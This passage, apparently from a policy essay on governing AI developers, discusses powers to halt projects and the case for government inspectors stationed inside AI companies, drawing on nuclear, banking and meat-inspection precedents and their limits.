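There are precedents for giving someone the power to stop work or exclude a firm. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. In the decades before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's clearing house inspected the banks that belonged to it and expelled those that failed. But the person who holds such a power may never use it. Switzerland's financial regulator was worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. OpenAI's directors did use their strongest power that year, when they removed the chief executive, but they could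 not make the decision last.

A developer will object that stopping alone lets its rivals get ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have the power take effect only after a set number of companies had agreed to it. They also acknowledge that publishing who can stop a project shows outsiders whom to pressure, and that some details must stay secret. Personal responsibility may make people too cautious, as when a surgeon refuses very sick patients to keep a low death rate. They propose judging whether the person considered the evidence and answered the objections, rather than how the decision turned out. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in the idea.

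### Resident inspectors

Governments could also put their own inspectors inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at every nuclear plant, and federal bank examiners work permanently at the largest banks, according to Charnock and colleagues. Meat companies face a stricter rule and may not slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is present.

Unlike invited evaluators, these inspectors have legal authority, and the company cannot ask them to leave. Bank supervisors can begin with a warning letter and eventually revoke a bank's licence. Such supervision combines the close access that Microsoft's committee had with the power to withhold permission, which worked against Volkswagen.

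Resident inspectors may grow too friendly with the people they inspect, which is why the nuclear commission rotates them and senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Governments can also lose interest in paying for inspections that rarely find anything, as the inspection game predicts. In March, *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) reported that the nuclear commission was close to final plans to cut safety and security inspections. By the end of the month, the commission had approved a smaller programme focused on the greatest risks, according to Nuclear News. That may be a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it shows that even this well-established precedent depends on continued political support.

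AI developers have particular reasons to be wary of government inspectors. An inspector who learns how to build a better model, or how to break an encryption method, would be a valuable target for foreign spies. The government might also want that knowledge for its own intelligence agencies. A law could ban inspectors from sharing it for any purpose except safety, but outsiders couldn't easily check whether inspectors obeyed. Companies would also have to give inspectors staff time and secure workspaces.

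An inspector at a nuclear plant can compare a pressure reading with an established limit. Even a well-protected inspector at an AI developer would often be unable to make such a comparison, because many of the most worrying kinds of AI behaviour have no agreed limit or method of measurement yet.
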